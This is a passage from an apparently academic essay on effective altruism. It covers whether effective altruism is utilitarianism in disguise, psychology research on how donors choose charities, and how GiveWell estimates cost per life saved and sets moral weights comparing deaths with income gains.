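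"Any reasonable value" could therefore work as a rule for keeping out racists, although people would argue about borderline cases, such as a donor who helps only members of her own religion. It would not satisfy Berg, because the movement would still include Chuck and effective altruists would have no grounds for advising him to give elsewhere. Berkey also warns that a movement that accepts a wide range of values may find it harder to defend controversial claims in public, and that its members may find it harder to work together.

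### Efficiency and effectiveness

Federico Zuolo (2019), in *Beyond Moral Efficiency*, argues that effective altruists treat effectiveness as if it were efficiency, a separate issue from whose values count. He defines an action as effective with respect to a value if it brings about a state of affairs that contains that value. An action is efficient if, among the feasible alternatives, it makes the best use of a fixed amount of resources to reach the value.

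Suppose a charity wants to protect everyone in a district from malaria. Supplying nets costs $5 a person in villages near the road and $50 a person in the hills. If the charity tries to protect as many people as its budget allows, it will supply the villages near the road and then move on to the next district. This is efficient, but it leaves people in the hills unprotected. If the charity pays to reach them, it protects fewer people for the same money but achieves its goal.

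Zuolo points out that effective altruists constantly calculate how much good each dollar does, and that "cost-effectiveness" is another word for efficiency. This fairly describes MacAskill's definition. Zuolo also considers Dan Pallotta's claim that effective altruism is not about efficiency, but Pallotta uses "efficiency" to mean low overheads, which don't show what a charity achieves.

Chuck's case shows why the distinction between effective and efficient giving is separate from Berg's. His sister's organisation may be effective at improving local care even if another group in the community would improve it more for the same money. Judged only by his own values, his gift would then be effective but inefficient. Berg does not separate effectiveness from efficiency, since she counts giving as effective if it is effective at "promoting, securing, or maximizing" the relevant good.

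Zuolo worries that people looking for efficient gifts will neglect causes that need years of work before they show any result, though he does not recommend waste. His examples of such causes are Gandhi's campaign for Indian independence, Martin Luther King's marches and Mandela's struggle against apartheid. Each had a low chance of success at the start, and the people who risked their lives were not using their resources efficiently, yet all three movements reached their goals.

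An effective altruist can reply that a small chance of an enormous benefit may be worth more than a modest benefit that is certain. Suppose one project is sure to produce 1,000 units of good, and a campaign that costs the same has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing 10 million. The campaign's expected value is 10,000 units, ten times the project's. Zuolo accepts that this reasoning could justify radical causes in principle, but doubts that it often would in practice, because effective altruists prefer benefits they can measure and can nearly always find a more urgent and specific problem to work on.

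This is a reasonable worry, but his examples are all movements that succeeded. Other movements demanded as much faith and sacrifice but failed, and an early supporter can't easily tell which kind she has joined. The examples show that an evaluator concerned with efficiency might have missed some of the greatest successes in history, but not that she would do worse over many decisions.

Gabriel gives a more specific reason for staying with a cause. He argues that abolitionists and civil rights campaigners benefited from doing so because it gave them specialist knowledge, won them supporters who admired their integrity, and kept them going when their chances of success fell. Berg counts the readiness to switch causes as an advantage of the impartial standard, but it may be a weakness in a political campaign that takes decades.

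### Charity as a matter of taste

Many people do not think they have to choose the charity that does the most good. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people how they should make various decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant relying more on personal preference than on objective measures, choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). Choosing art scored higher (5.68), while investments (3.74) and medical treatments (3.42) scored much lower.

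In a second experiment, 404 people read about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. For $100, one could feed five children in Africa for a month, and the other could give a homeless person in her community two hours of job training. Participants who read that Mary felt an emotional connection to helping people in local communities tended to say that she should give to the local charity, averaging 3.00 on a scale from 1 (definitely the local charity) to 7 (definitely the African one). But when asked which charity she should choose to do the greatest good for the greatest number, they leaned towards the African one, averaging 4.55.

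That second figure is slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. When Mary felt connected to people in poor countries, the figure was 5.59. Her feelings may therefore have influenced both where participants thought she should give and what they thought would do the most good.

The third experiment gave 401 people an imaginary $250, either to donate or to invest, and a website that rated 18 options for effectiveness or financial return. Among donors, 32 per cent chose the highest-rated option, compared with 50 per cent of investors. The donors believed that someone could rate their options objectively, and were slightly more confident of this than the investors were. They also took the ratings into account, since only about 6 per cent would have chosen the top charity at random.

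The researchers then asked 419 people to imagine being either the president of a medical research centre or a private donor, and to choose which of three departments at the centre should receive some money. Arthritis had an effectiveness rating of 92, heart disease 86 and cancer 74. The "presidents" chose higher-rated departments than the "donors" did. When the researchers left out the ratings, the two groups chose similarly.

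In a final experiment, 227 people judged someone else's choice. They rated the quality of a president's decision 5.65 out of 7 if he funded the department with the highest rating, and 3.89 if he funded the one with the lowest. For a private donor the drop was much smaller, from 5.56 to 4.83. People seem to expect someone who manages money for others to do the most good with it, but they give donors more freedom with their own.

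Most of these choices were hypothetical, and what people believe about giving can't show whether they are right. But the results support Berg's view that value-effectiveness is close to common sense. In two more studies, Berman and colleagues found that participants were more likely to choose the most effective option when the causes were similar. So donors may be more willing to take advice about which cancer charity to support than advice to support something other than cancer research.

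Later work is consistent with this. In *The Many Obstacles to Effective Giving* (2020), correcting people's misconceptions and telling them about effectiveness increased effective donations, but some donors still followed their personal preferences. In a review of the psychology of giving, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) suggest that the tendency to see charity as subjective may be the most fundamental obstacle to effective giving. No one seems to have published a direct replication of Berman and colleagues' experiments. The closest is *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), which repeated four older studies of biases in charitable giving with 1,403 American participants.

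Telling donors that their reasons are wrong could also lead them to give less. Yascha Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, argues that most people give because they feel connected to their community or grateful to their old university, and that if effective altruists tell them to give elsewhere, they may not give at all. He offers no data, but Berman and colleagues also warn that information about effectiveness could reduce giving if it weakened people's emotional connection to a cause.

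Berg considers whether effective altruists could avoid this by welcoming every donor in public and later steering them towards charities that are effective overall. In 2014, for example, people poured buckets of ice water over themselves to raise money for research into the nerve disease ALS. Some effective altruists complained that the campaign was taking money from better charities, when they could have tried to recruit its donors. Berg thinks people would feel manipulated if effective altruists hid their real aim. If effective altruists were open about it, they would be asking people to give while telling them their choice of charity was second best, which she thinks would sound condescending and persuade few.

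## Whether the definition is utilitarianism under another name

Judith Lichtenberg, whom Berg considers wrong but not very wrong, is one of many critics who equate effective altruism with a moral theory. MacAskill quotes two more. The philosopher John Gray wrote of "utilitarian effective altruists", and the priest and journalist Giles Fraser thought the movement's big idea was "a broadly utilitarian/rationalist approach to doing good". As an argument, the charge runs like this:

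1. Effective altruists try to do the most good, measure good by wellbeing, and give everyone's wellbeing the same weight.
2. Maximising, welfarism and impartiality are the marks of utilitarianism.
3. So effective altruism is utilitarian in substance, whatever its supporters call it.
4. So the objections to utilitarianism are also objections to effective altruism.

If the last step is right, the woman with $1,000 can reject the advice to buy nets for any reason she has for rejecting utilitarianism. But an objection to utilitarianism applies to effective altruism only if effective altruists share the part of utilitarianism it concerns. Utilitarianism has more than three parts, and most objections concern only one or two. Anyone appalled by the Transplant case, for example, objects that utilitarians recognise no side constraints.

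### Pearlman and the charity that does a hundredth as much

In the 1970s the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that utilitarianism alienates people from the projects and relationships that make their lives their own. Gray and the philosopher Amia Srinivasan later made much the same objection to effective altruism. Gray complained that effective altruists have to treat their own lives as mere "means to the greatest good". In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, Jeff McMahan (2016) replied that reviving Williams's objection was not enough, and that critics had to find a mistake in the arguments that Singer and others actually give, which do not depend on utilitarianism.

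Savannah Pearlman sides with the critics in *Is Effective Altruism Inherently Utilitarian?* (2021). She asks whether effective altruism could exist without the tenets of utilitarianism, which she lists as consequentialism, impartiality and hedonism (the view that only pleasure is good in itself). She grants that effective altruists would not kill a patient for his organs or demand unlimited sacrifice, but she thinks this shows only that effective altruism and utilitarianism are not identical.

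Pearlman's main argument concerns a donor who picks a charity that does a hundredth as much good as another. She thinks effective altruists would see this choice as a violation of their core principles and, barring unusual circumstances, as morally wrong. If they merely wanted people to do good, they would have no complaint, because the donor has done some. She infers that they must believe in a more specific obligation, to do good as effectively as possible. She concludes that effective altruism is "inherently Utilitarian in character" and that critics may fairly use objections to utilitarianism against it.

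Pearlman is right that "do good" is too weak a description of what effective altruists want. But her argument shows only that effective altruism shares one feature with utilitarianism, and as one reader pointed out, that doesn't make an objection to a different feature of utilitarianism apply to effective altruism. She also equates welfarism with hedonism, although someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in friendship and achievement is a welfarist and not a hedonist. Berkey might call the donor's choice wrong, but the effective altruist leaders who wanted a non-normative definition need not.

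### Rubenstein on maximising and welfare

In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein reviews the books that Singer and MacAskill published in 2015. She begins with Carol Sue Snowden, a frugal librarian in Ohio who left over $1 million to her library and seven local schools. Most people would admire this, but by effective altruists' standards Snowden should have given the money elsewhere.

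Rubenstein accepts more of their case than this opening suggests. She repeats MacAskill's comparison between spending $50,000 to train one guide dog and spending it on surgery that saves 500 people in a poor country from going blind. One of those people could ask a donor why she had funded a five-hundredth of a guide dog instead. Rubenstein thinks donors should face this question, though there may be good answers to it.

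She finds the "shadow of utilitarianism" in both books' treatment of human equality. Many moral theories hold that everyone has equal worth, but the idea that we honour this worth by increasing welfare as much as possible is most closely associated with utilitarianism. She also thinks maximising encourages a narrow focus on welfare. People who want to do the most good have to compare very different charities, so they need a common unit, and welfare is easier to measure than justice or fairness.

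This gives her a better argument than pointing out that two of the movement's leading authors are utilitarians. If she is right, evaluators who start out open to every value will tend to end up counting wellbeing, and MacAskill's tentative assumption may last much longer than "tentative" suggests. Her example is a child with malaria. The illness is a misfortune when judged by welfare alone. If a corrupt elite with foreign backing has drained the public health budget, it is also an injustice, and anger is an appropriate response. A net protects the child equally well in both cases, so a count of illnesses prevented doesn't reflect the injustice.

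Rubenstein would like an organisation roughly like GiveWell that compares charities rigorously but also considers justice, equality and fairness. She leaves open whether it could work. If one charity did better on welfare and another on justice, the organisation's staff would have to weigh the two values or leave the choice to the donor. Weighing them would bring the staff close to maximising a broader kind of good.

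### Crary's objection to "the most good"

Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) sets aside the question of whether effective altruists must be consequentialists. She thinks the phrase "the most good" is confused, and if so, it hardly matters which theory its users hold. To rank outcomes, they adopt what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, from which no one's attachments affect the judgement. Crary believes that people who reason from this detached position lose the ability to recognise what matters.

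Crary draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, philosophers at Oxford during and after the Second World War. They allowed that values can be perfectly objective and still be visible only to someone with the right sensibility. For instance, a joke may really be cruel, but a listener with no feeling for humiliation will miss the cruelty. On the kind of virtue ethics Crary favours, an act is right if it shows a just sensitivity to the circumstances. She argues that effective altruists have excluded this view before they compare any charities.

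Foot accepted that when a benevolent person aims at other people's wellbeing, it makes sense to call some states of affairs better than others. But she held that we find this aim "within morality, forming part of it", so we cannot use it as an external standard for judging everything we do. Other parts of morality, such as justice, have their own aims.

Suppose the woman owes her $1,000 to a carpenter who mended her roof, and she is tempted to buy nets with it. Someone who believes in side constraints may say that the nets would do more good but that she has to pay the carpenter anyway. On Crary's view even this concedes too much, because the situation calls for justice and not benevolence, so paying the carpenter leads to the morally best result. Adding side constraints to the definition, as MacAskill and Pummer did, does not meet her objection, because the amended definition still assumes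 a ranking of outcomes and then forbids some ways of reaching the best one.

A forum post, *Alice Crary's philosophical-institutional critique of EA*, suggests that justice might be part of the good, so that effective altruists would maximise a weighted sum of justice and benevolence. This does not answer Crary's objection, which is to the adding itself. If paid debts counted towards the total, the woman ought to cheat her carpenter whenever doing so would lead two other people to pay their debts.

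Effective altruists can make better use of what Crary concedes about benevolence. The woman in the original case owes the money to nobody and wants to help people with it. She can ask which gift would benefit others most without ranking every possible outcome from the point of view of the universe. If "the most good" meant only "the greatest benefit to others", most of GiveWell's research could continue. But she could no longer learn from it which gift was best overall, because she would first have to judge whether the situation called for benevolence or for gratitude to the nurses, and she couldn't settle that with research on nets.

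Crary's claim about perception also supports less than she wants. Unlike the woman who saw what the night nurses did for her father, a donor never sees the child who would have caught malaria without a net. But a sensitive person can still respond to facts she has only read about, including how many children are at risk. Evaluators may well need the judgement of people who have lived with malaria, but that is a reason to consult them before comparing charities rather than to abandon the comparison.

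Crary also argues that the detached standpoint distorts what evaluators recommend. In 2019, Animal Charity Evaluators gave eight farmed-animal organisations one of its two highest ratings, and six of them worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. It said it was more confident in its assessments of such work than in those of long-term systemic change. Crary thinks this approach undervalues groups such as vegan organisations that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States.

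Defenders have replied that effective altruists can also evaluate political campaigns, and should use better tools to do so. Crary accepts part of this, but thinks it is confused to judge an attempt to change a society's norms by its causal effects. Her ratings data don't support one position over the other, because evaluators with poor tools might well produce the same list as evaluators with a mistaken idea of morality.

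### MacAskill's three denials

MacAskill answers the charge that effective altruism is just utilitarianism by listing three claims that utilitarians make and effective altruists do not. These are that people must always sacrifice their own interests when others would gain more, that the good is the sum total of wellbeing, and that the end justifies any means. The movement has a strong norm against reasoning in that last way.

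The first two denials concern what utilitarianism demands and permits. A project that nobody has to join cannot demand too much of anyone, so the case of the man with dirty shoes is no objection to it. But Rubenstein objects to the standard by which effective altruists measure success, and making the project voluntary doesn't improve that standard. Similarly, someone who objected to a prize for the longest novel because they thought length had little to do with quality would still object if entry were optional and plagiarists were disqualified.

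MacAskill's third denial does concern the standard, and it partly succeeds because his definition includes egalitarians and prioritarians. But the definition still requires everyone, for now, to measure success by wellbeing. None of the three denials concerns impartiality, the feature that matters most to a donor who cares about closeness.

MacAskill also argues that effective altruism is consistent with any moral view because it makes no moral claims, but the same is true of stamp collecting. His more substantial argument is that effective altruism is "part of the morally good life" on any view that values wellbeing and accepts a pro tanto reason to promote the good. This goes a little too far, because someone can have a reason to take up a project and better reasons to spend her time and money on something else.

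### Chappell's efficient benevolence

Chappell wrote a direct reply to Pearlman, *Is Effective Altruism "Inherently Utilitarian"?* (2021), in which he separates three features of utilitarianism:

- **No constraints:** people should do whatever produces the most good, no matter what harm they do along the way.
- **Unlimited beneficence:** immoral acts aside, they should do the most good, no matter what it costs them.
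- **Efficient benevolence:** immoral acts aside, they should use whatever resources they have set aside for benevolent ends to do the most good.

Chappell argues that effective altruists are committed to only one component of utilitarianism, efficient benevolence, and that most objections to utilitarianism concern the other two. A follower of Ross could accept efficient benevolence without changing the rest of his moral theory. Chappell thinks anyone who rejects it would need a theory that tolerates "gratuitous inefficiency".

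This is a better answer to Pearlman than MacAskill's. It explains what is wrong with choosing a charity that does a hundredth as much good, and it doesn't imply an unlimited duty to give. The first reader to comment complained that it demanded too little, since an egoist who set aside nothing for others could accept it. Chappell replied that effective altruists also tend to believe that people should give a non-trivial share of their resources, and that every plausible moral view implies the same.

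Another reader thought efficient benevolence demanded too much. It seemed to forbid giving money to an orchestra, or to a friend behind on his car payments, while allowing the donor to spend the same sum on a steak dinner. Chappell answered that he meant only to limit what counts as genuine benevolence. In his view, donors may support the orchestra with money they would otherwise spend on themselves, which is better than buying steak, but these gifts can't replace effective donations. He admitted he had probably expressed the original claim poorly.

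On this clarified view, the woman may give to the hospice as long as she counts the gift as personal spending, like her restaurant meals. Rubenstein notes that Singer similarly does not object to people joining the Ice Bucket Challenge if they treat it as a kind of luxury spending. She thinks this is a fair reply to donors who give mainly to express love or friendship. Effective altruists mainly distinguish doing the most good from everything else, but they can still recognise that supporting a friend's cause is different from buying an expensive stereo.

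The reply fits the hospice case less well. The woman wants dying people to have someone with them at night, which is benevolence in any ordinary sense. Her gift may be inefficient, but not *gratuitously* so, because she has a reason to prefer these nurses. Herman and others who think benevolence may express the giver's own commitments could fairly complain that Chappell has excluded their view by definition.

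His list also omits welfarism, adding up and impartiality. These are ways of spelling out "the most good", which he uses in all three claims without analysing. A third reader pointed out that some non-utilitarians deny that the phrase is coherent, and asked how people should trade off different degrees of justice. Chappell recommended the paper *Effective Justice*, in which Pummer and the philosopher Roger Crisp argue for maximising justice. Their argument might interest Rubenstein but would not persuade Crary.

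### Berkey's commitments

Berkey includes a duty to contribute among effective altruism's four core commitments, so he can't reply that it demands nothing. He has to show that the commitments don't amount to utilitarianism, and he takes the disputed parts one at a time. People can count everyone's interests equally when choosing a charity and still refuse to steal from a rich neighbour to give more. They can also prefer an outcome in which one person has 20 units of wellbeing and another has 50 to one in which the first has 15 and the second 56, even though the total they prefer is lower (70 rather than 71).

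Berkey argues that well-off people must take the equal importance of other people's needs seriously enough that it shapes how they live. He expects this to require much more than a trivial sacrifice, but he leaves the exact amount open and thinks they may spend a substantial part of their resources on family and friends. A critic can therefore object that the demand is too high, but not that it is unlimited.

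Berkey's account is also less welfarist than MacAskill's. Berkey holds that needs and interests give us strong reasons to act, which leaves room for other reasons. A supporter who values justice for its own sake doesn't have to set that belief aside as a working assumption. So Rubenstein's complaint about welfare is weaker against Berkey's commitments than against MacAskill's definition, though it may still apply to the charities that evaluators recommend.

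Berkey is much stricter about impartiality. He thinks supporters may discount an animal's suffering only modestly relative to an equal amount of human suffering. They must give the interests of future people who will exist whatever we do at least as much weight as those of people alive now. He gives up nearly everything that makes utilitarianism notorious but keeps impartiality, the part that a donor moved by nationality or community is most likely to reject.

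### Sebo: how a project can fail where a theory cannot

Jeff Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, accepts that effective altruism is a practical project and argues that this has drawbacks as well as benefits. Critics say utilitarianism demands too much sacrifice and permits injustice. Effective altruists can answer both objections by limiting how much they give and respecting people's rights. But critics also argue that nobody knows enough to work out what does the most good, and that people who try to do the most good may end up doing less, which Sebo calls the esoterica objection. He thinks a project may be more vulnerable than a theory to these last two objections.

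A utilitarian can accept the esoterica objection, because her theory is about what makes acts right. If people would produce more wellbeing by believing in the Ten Commandments, she should persuade them to do so and burn the works of Bentham and Mill, but utilitarianism could still be true. Effective altruists can't give the same answer, because effective altruism is a project, and the point of a project is at least partly to carry it out. If people would do the most good by following their passions and supporting local charities, the project would effectively be over.

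Sebo does not object to indirect methods in themselves. A footballer who wants to win the World Cup shouldn't calculate how each pass affects her chances, but she can choose her training and tactics with that goal in mind. Sebo sees a problem in three situations: the ultimate aim becomes so remote that effective altruists resemble an astronomy club that calls itself a string theory club, they have to systematically deceive the public about what they are doing, or they have to deceive themselves.

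His own hypothesis is that effective altruism has each of these features to a moderate and harmless degree, though he does not claim to have fully defended it. He also has a doubt about the objection itself, which requires people to be bad at estimating the effects of their actions except when they estimate that making such estimates does harm.

Sebo's argument implies, though he doesn't stress it, that if effective altruism could collapse while utilitarianism remained true, the two cannot be the same thing. But they could still share a standard of success, so this does not answer Rubenstein or Crary.

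### What supporters believe

Many supporters are utilitarians. MacAskill reports that in the 2017 survey, 52.8 per cent of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent towards another form of consequentialism. Another 5.2 per cent chose virtue ethics and 3.9 per cent deontology, on which some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes, while 25.5 per cent had no opinion or didn't know the terms. He warns that the sample was not random, because anyone could choose to answer. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. One told him they had taken utilitarianism to mean any moral theory that a utility function can represent.

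*EA Survey 2019: Community Demographics & Characteristics* (Neil Dullaghan, 2019) reports that 80.7 per cent of respondents identified with consequentialism. The survey had 2,513 valid responses, and its sample was also not representative. The 2017 figure was 65.4 per cent, or 88 per cent if people with no opinion are left out, so the apparent increase depends on how each survey treated them.

The most recent survey had about 1,850 responses. *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports respondents' views on several ideas connected with effective altruism, but not on moral theories. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with being roughly risk-neutral even if that made them more likely to achieve nothing. Someone who simply wants to maximise expected wellbeing should agree, so the result is some evidence that supporters don't all reason like textbook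 utilitarians.

Membership figures can't settle what the idea implies. Most of the vegetarians in a town may be Hindus, but an atheist can have good reasons not to eat meat. Berkey mentions the movement's few deontologists and virtue ethicists in its defence, but their membership doesn't prove that their theories are compatible with it, because people can hold conflicting beliefs. The figures are more useful for predicting how the movement will develop. MacAskill would revise the welfarist assumption if people in the movement became convinced that it was mistaken, but a mostly utilitarian community is unlikely to reach that conclusion.

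### What is shared and what is not

Which parts of utilitarianism effective altruists share depends on whose account of effective altruism one accepts.

| Part of utilitarianism | MacAskill's definition | Berkey's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Makes no claim about which acts are right | Not required |
| Welfarism | Shared as a working assumption | Not required, though interests give strong reasons |
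| Adding up | Not required | Not required |
| Impartiality | Shared, for judging how good outcomes are | Shared, and it also governs what people have reason to do |
| Maximising | Shared, for resources already set aside | Shared, for the resources a person is obliged to give |
| No side constraints | Not shared | Not shared |
| No limit on sacrifice | Not shared | Not shared, though well-off people must give something |

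Neither account includes enough of utilitarianism's claims to be equivalent to it, and the most famous objections to utilitarianism, that it can require killing innocent people and giving without limit, do not apply to either. Both accounts are still open to objections to impartiality and to always preferring the larger benefit. Objections to counting only wellbeing apply to MacAskill's definition as long as it keeps that working assumption. Crary's objection would apply to both accounts if she were right that outcomes have no overall ranking.

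The woman with $1,000 therefore can't dismiss the case for the nets by pointing out that a utilitarian surgeon might kill his patient. She can argue that her debt to the nurses, or her place in the town, gives her a reason that an impartial count of benefits leaves out. Many non-utilitarians would disagree with her about how much that reason weighs against 200 nets.

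## How cost-effectiveness is calculated, and where value judgements enter

Before the woman with $1,000 can compare buying two hundred nets with other uses of her money, someone has to estimate how many deaths the nets will prevent, and then decide how much preventing a death matters compared with other benefits, such as a higher income or relief from a disability. The estimate depends mostly on evidence, but the decision depends partly on values, so people who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about how to compare the benefits.

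### From a grant to a life saved

GiveWell (2024) uses a grant to Malaria Consortium to explain its method. The charity gives young children in Nigeria monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during peak malaria season. The table follows $3,000 of that grant.

| What GiveWell estimates | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly courses delivered | 2,189 | Each costs about $1.37 |
| Children protected for the whole season | 498 | A child needs 4.4 courses on average |
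| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine | 4.1 | Local death rates, including older children whom the programme protects indirectly |
| Deaths expected in the high season | 2.9 | About 70 per cent of malaria deaths occur then |
| Deaths the medicine prevents | 1.3 | Studies suggest that it cuts these deaths by 46 per cent |
| Deaths prevented after other funders react | 1.0 | Some will move their money to other programmes |

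Saving a life costs $3,000 even though a course costs little more than a dollar, because nearly all of the 498 children would have survived anyway. The adjustment for other funders reduces the benefit by about a quarter, but it depends on a prediction of what those funders will do.

Costs also vary by place. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium, one in the Nigerian state of Borno at about $3,500 per life saved and one in Togo at $6,500. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) gives averages for 2022 to 2024: $3,500 per life for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for nets. A net costs about $6, so the woman's $1,000 would buy about 167 nets, not 200. On average her donation would save 0.18 of a life, so eleven donors like her would save about two children.

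A charity's average cost per life saved can mislead donors about what their own gifts will achieve. GiveWell imagines a charity that spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, saving a life for every $5,000, and its next $2 million in areas with less malaria, saving a life for every $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life, but donations made after the first $1 million save one life for every $8,000.

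Evaluators also have to judge how far old studies apply to new places. In trials, vitamin A supplements cut young children's risk of death by 19 per cent on average, but GiveWell expects a reduction of only 1 to 11 per cent in the places where it models the programme today. This judgement is empirical, so better data could show it to be wrong. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. When two charities score about the same, GiveWell relies heavily on other information, such as their track records.

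### Comparing a death with a doubled income

The table doesn't include a value for a life. An evaluator who funded only life-saving programmes could almost avoid setting one, but GiveWell also considers programmes that raise incomes or treat disabilities, and it uses moral weights to compare them. GiveWell (2025) assigns 1 unit to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 134 to preventing the death of a five-year-old, 86 to preventing the death of a forty-year-old, and 30 to preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot, a deformity present from birth. A programme that prevented the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 units each, would score 12,700.

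A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the weights. Preventing a death costs $5,000 and counts for 100 units, while doubling someone's consumption for a year counts for 1 unit.

| Use of $1,000 | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing deaths | (1,000 ÷ 5,000) × 100 | 20 |
| Cash for someone living on $500 a year | log₂(1,500 ÷ 500) | 1.58 |
| Cash for someone living on $50,000 a year | log₂(51,000 ÷ 50,000) | 0.029 |

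The logarithm measures income gains in doublings. Going from $500 to $1,000 is one doubling and reaching $2,000 is a second, so going from $500 to $1,500 is 1.58 doublings. Preventing deaths does almost 13 times as much good as giving cash to the poor person, and cash does more good only if preventing a death is worth less than about 8 units. A donor could therefore think GiveWell's weight for a death is ten times too high and still choose prevention.

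$1,000 does about 55 times as much good for the poor person as for the rich one. This follows from the assumption that every doubling is worth the same, whether it takes someone from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. The assumption is about how much money improves a life. A prioritarian would add a special concern for the worst off, which the assumption doesn't include.

However, the example understates the benefit of cash by assuming that one person receives all the money and spends it within a year. In practice, households share it, so several people each gain the first and most valuable dollars, and some of the benefit lasts beyond the first year. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* models a $1 million donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The money reaches 3,323 people, whose consumption rises by 76 per cent in the first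 year, and the gains over the following nine years add up to more than the first year's. The total is 5,736 units, or 5.7 per $1,000. If the example used that figure, the order would reverse when a death counted for less than about 29 units.

The gap has narrowed further because newer studies found that fewer infants died in households that received cash and that neighbours benefited when recipients spent it. GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's main programme at three to four times its benchmark of about 3 units per $1,000, or roughly 9 to 12 units. Malaria prevention still scores higher, at 20. But if a death counted for 47 units, as a young child's did at GiveWell until 2019, prevention would score 9.4, close to the figure for cash. The cash figure would also fall a little, since it includes infant deaths prevented. Malaria prevention therefore ranks above cash under a range of value judgements,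 but a much narrower range than the simple example suggests.

GiveWell funds few programmes that are only slightly more cost-effective than cash transfers. As of May 2026, a programme normally has to score at least six times the benchmark. GiveWell's weights therefore have a large effect on where money goes. In 2025, it directed 39 per cent of its funding to malaria and 3 per cent to programmes that raise incomes, which it calls livelihoods.

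### How GiveWell chose its weights

In 2008 GiveWell said that it preferred to leave major value judgements to donors when practical. By 2017 it was asking its own staff to propose weights. Staff considered factors such as life expectancy, the grief a death causes and how a child develops into a person. In August 2019 the resulting weights were 47 for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone older. GiveWell came to think this method was flawed because its staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and because the weights could change whenever staff left or joined.

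It therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main methods. In one, the interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would reduce this to 15, and asked how much the respondent would pay for the medicine. The average answer was $204 for a child under five and $169 for someone older. Dividing these amounts by the reduction in risk, 5 in 1,000, gives about $41,000 and $34,000 per life.

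In the other method, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while another might save five and give $1,000 to each of ten. IDinsight then converted the answers into GiveWell's units.

| Source of weights | Death under five | Death at five or older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
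| Survey: willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

Under both methods, respondents placed a higher value on preventing deaths than GiveWell's staff had, and they valued young children above older people, reversing the staff's order. But the numbers are fragile. Only about 34 per cent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk of death, though IDinsight based its willingness-to-pay results on the 62 per cent who showed a basic understanding of the maths. In an earlier pilot, people offered only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. If the main survey had asked about a risk reduction 30 times as large and people had again offered only about twice as much, the implied value of a life would have been a fifteenth as high, and the weight of 143 would have been about 10.

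The survey also found a disagreement that no average can represent. When choosing between programmes, 38 per cent of respondents always preferred saving a child's life, even against $10 million in cash transfers. Some spoke of the sanctity of life and said it could not be compared with cash. In 2025 IDinsight tried several ways of making the questions more realistic, but its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya still refused to name any number of cash recipients that would outweigh one more child's life. These people may have been reluctant to sound callous. But if they meant what they said, they were rejecting the idea of a moral weight, and an analyst who turns their answer into a large number is overriding their view.

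GiveWell asks how far an evaluator should defer to such a survey. People's preferences are central if wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, but if it consists in something more objective, their preferences are evidence about it and can be mistaken. A survey can't settle this old dispute in moral philosophy. It is a separate question whether recipients have a right to decide even when they are mistaken.

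GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and set the value of preventing a death at 100 for both children and adults. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust that value by age. The weights now start at 84 for a newborn, peak at 134 for children aged five to nine and fall to 12 for people over 80. GiveWell is not simply maximising years of life, because it gives a newborn less weight than a five-year-old, who has fewer years ahead.

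GiveWell attributes its approach to "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, Hassenfeld says that choosing the weights raises philosophical questions that GiveWell has no particular advantage in answering. The organisation offers a tool that lets donors enter their own weights. It has also begun to fund livelihoods programmes that would meet its usual threshold for a donor who gives income gains twice the standard weight.

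Other evaluators have reached similar weights. Open Philanthropy doubled the weight it gave to health relative to income in poor countries, so that it valued a year of healthy life at about 2.9 doublings of income, compared with GiveWell's 2.3. This agreement is not strong evidence that the numbers are right, because evaluators borrow from each other. In the same revision, Open Philanthropy adopted GiveWell's approach to deaths at different ages.

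### Life years and disability

Health economists use two units to measure health. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost, through early death or through illness and disability. Each condition has a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.4 and then dies twenty years early loses 4 + 20 = 24 years of healthy life, or 24 DALYs.

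GiveWell uses the part of the DALY that measures illness and disability. To value a healthy year, it divided the value of preventing a death at each age from ten upwards by the remaining life expectancy at that age, then averaged the results to get 2.3 units. It uses a disability weight of 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so curing 100 children for 50 years each is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

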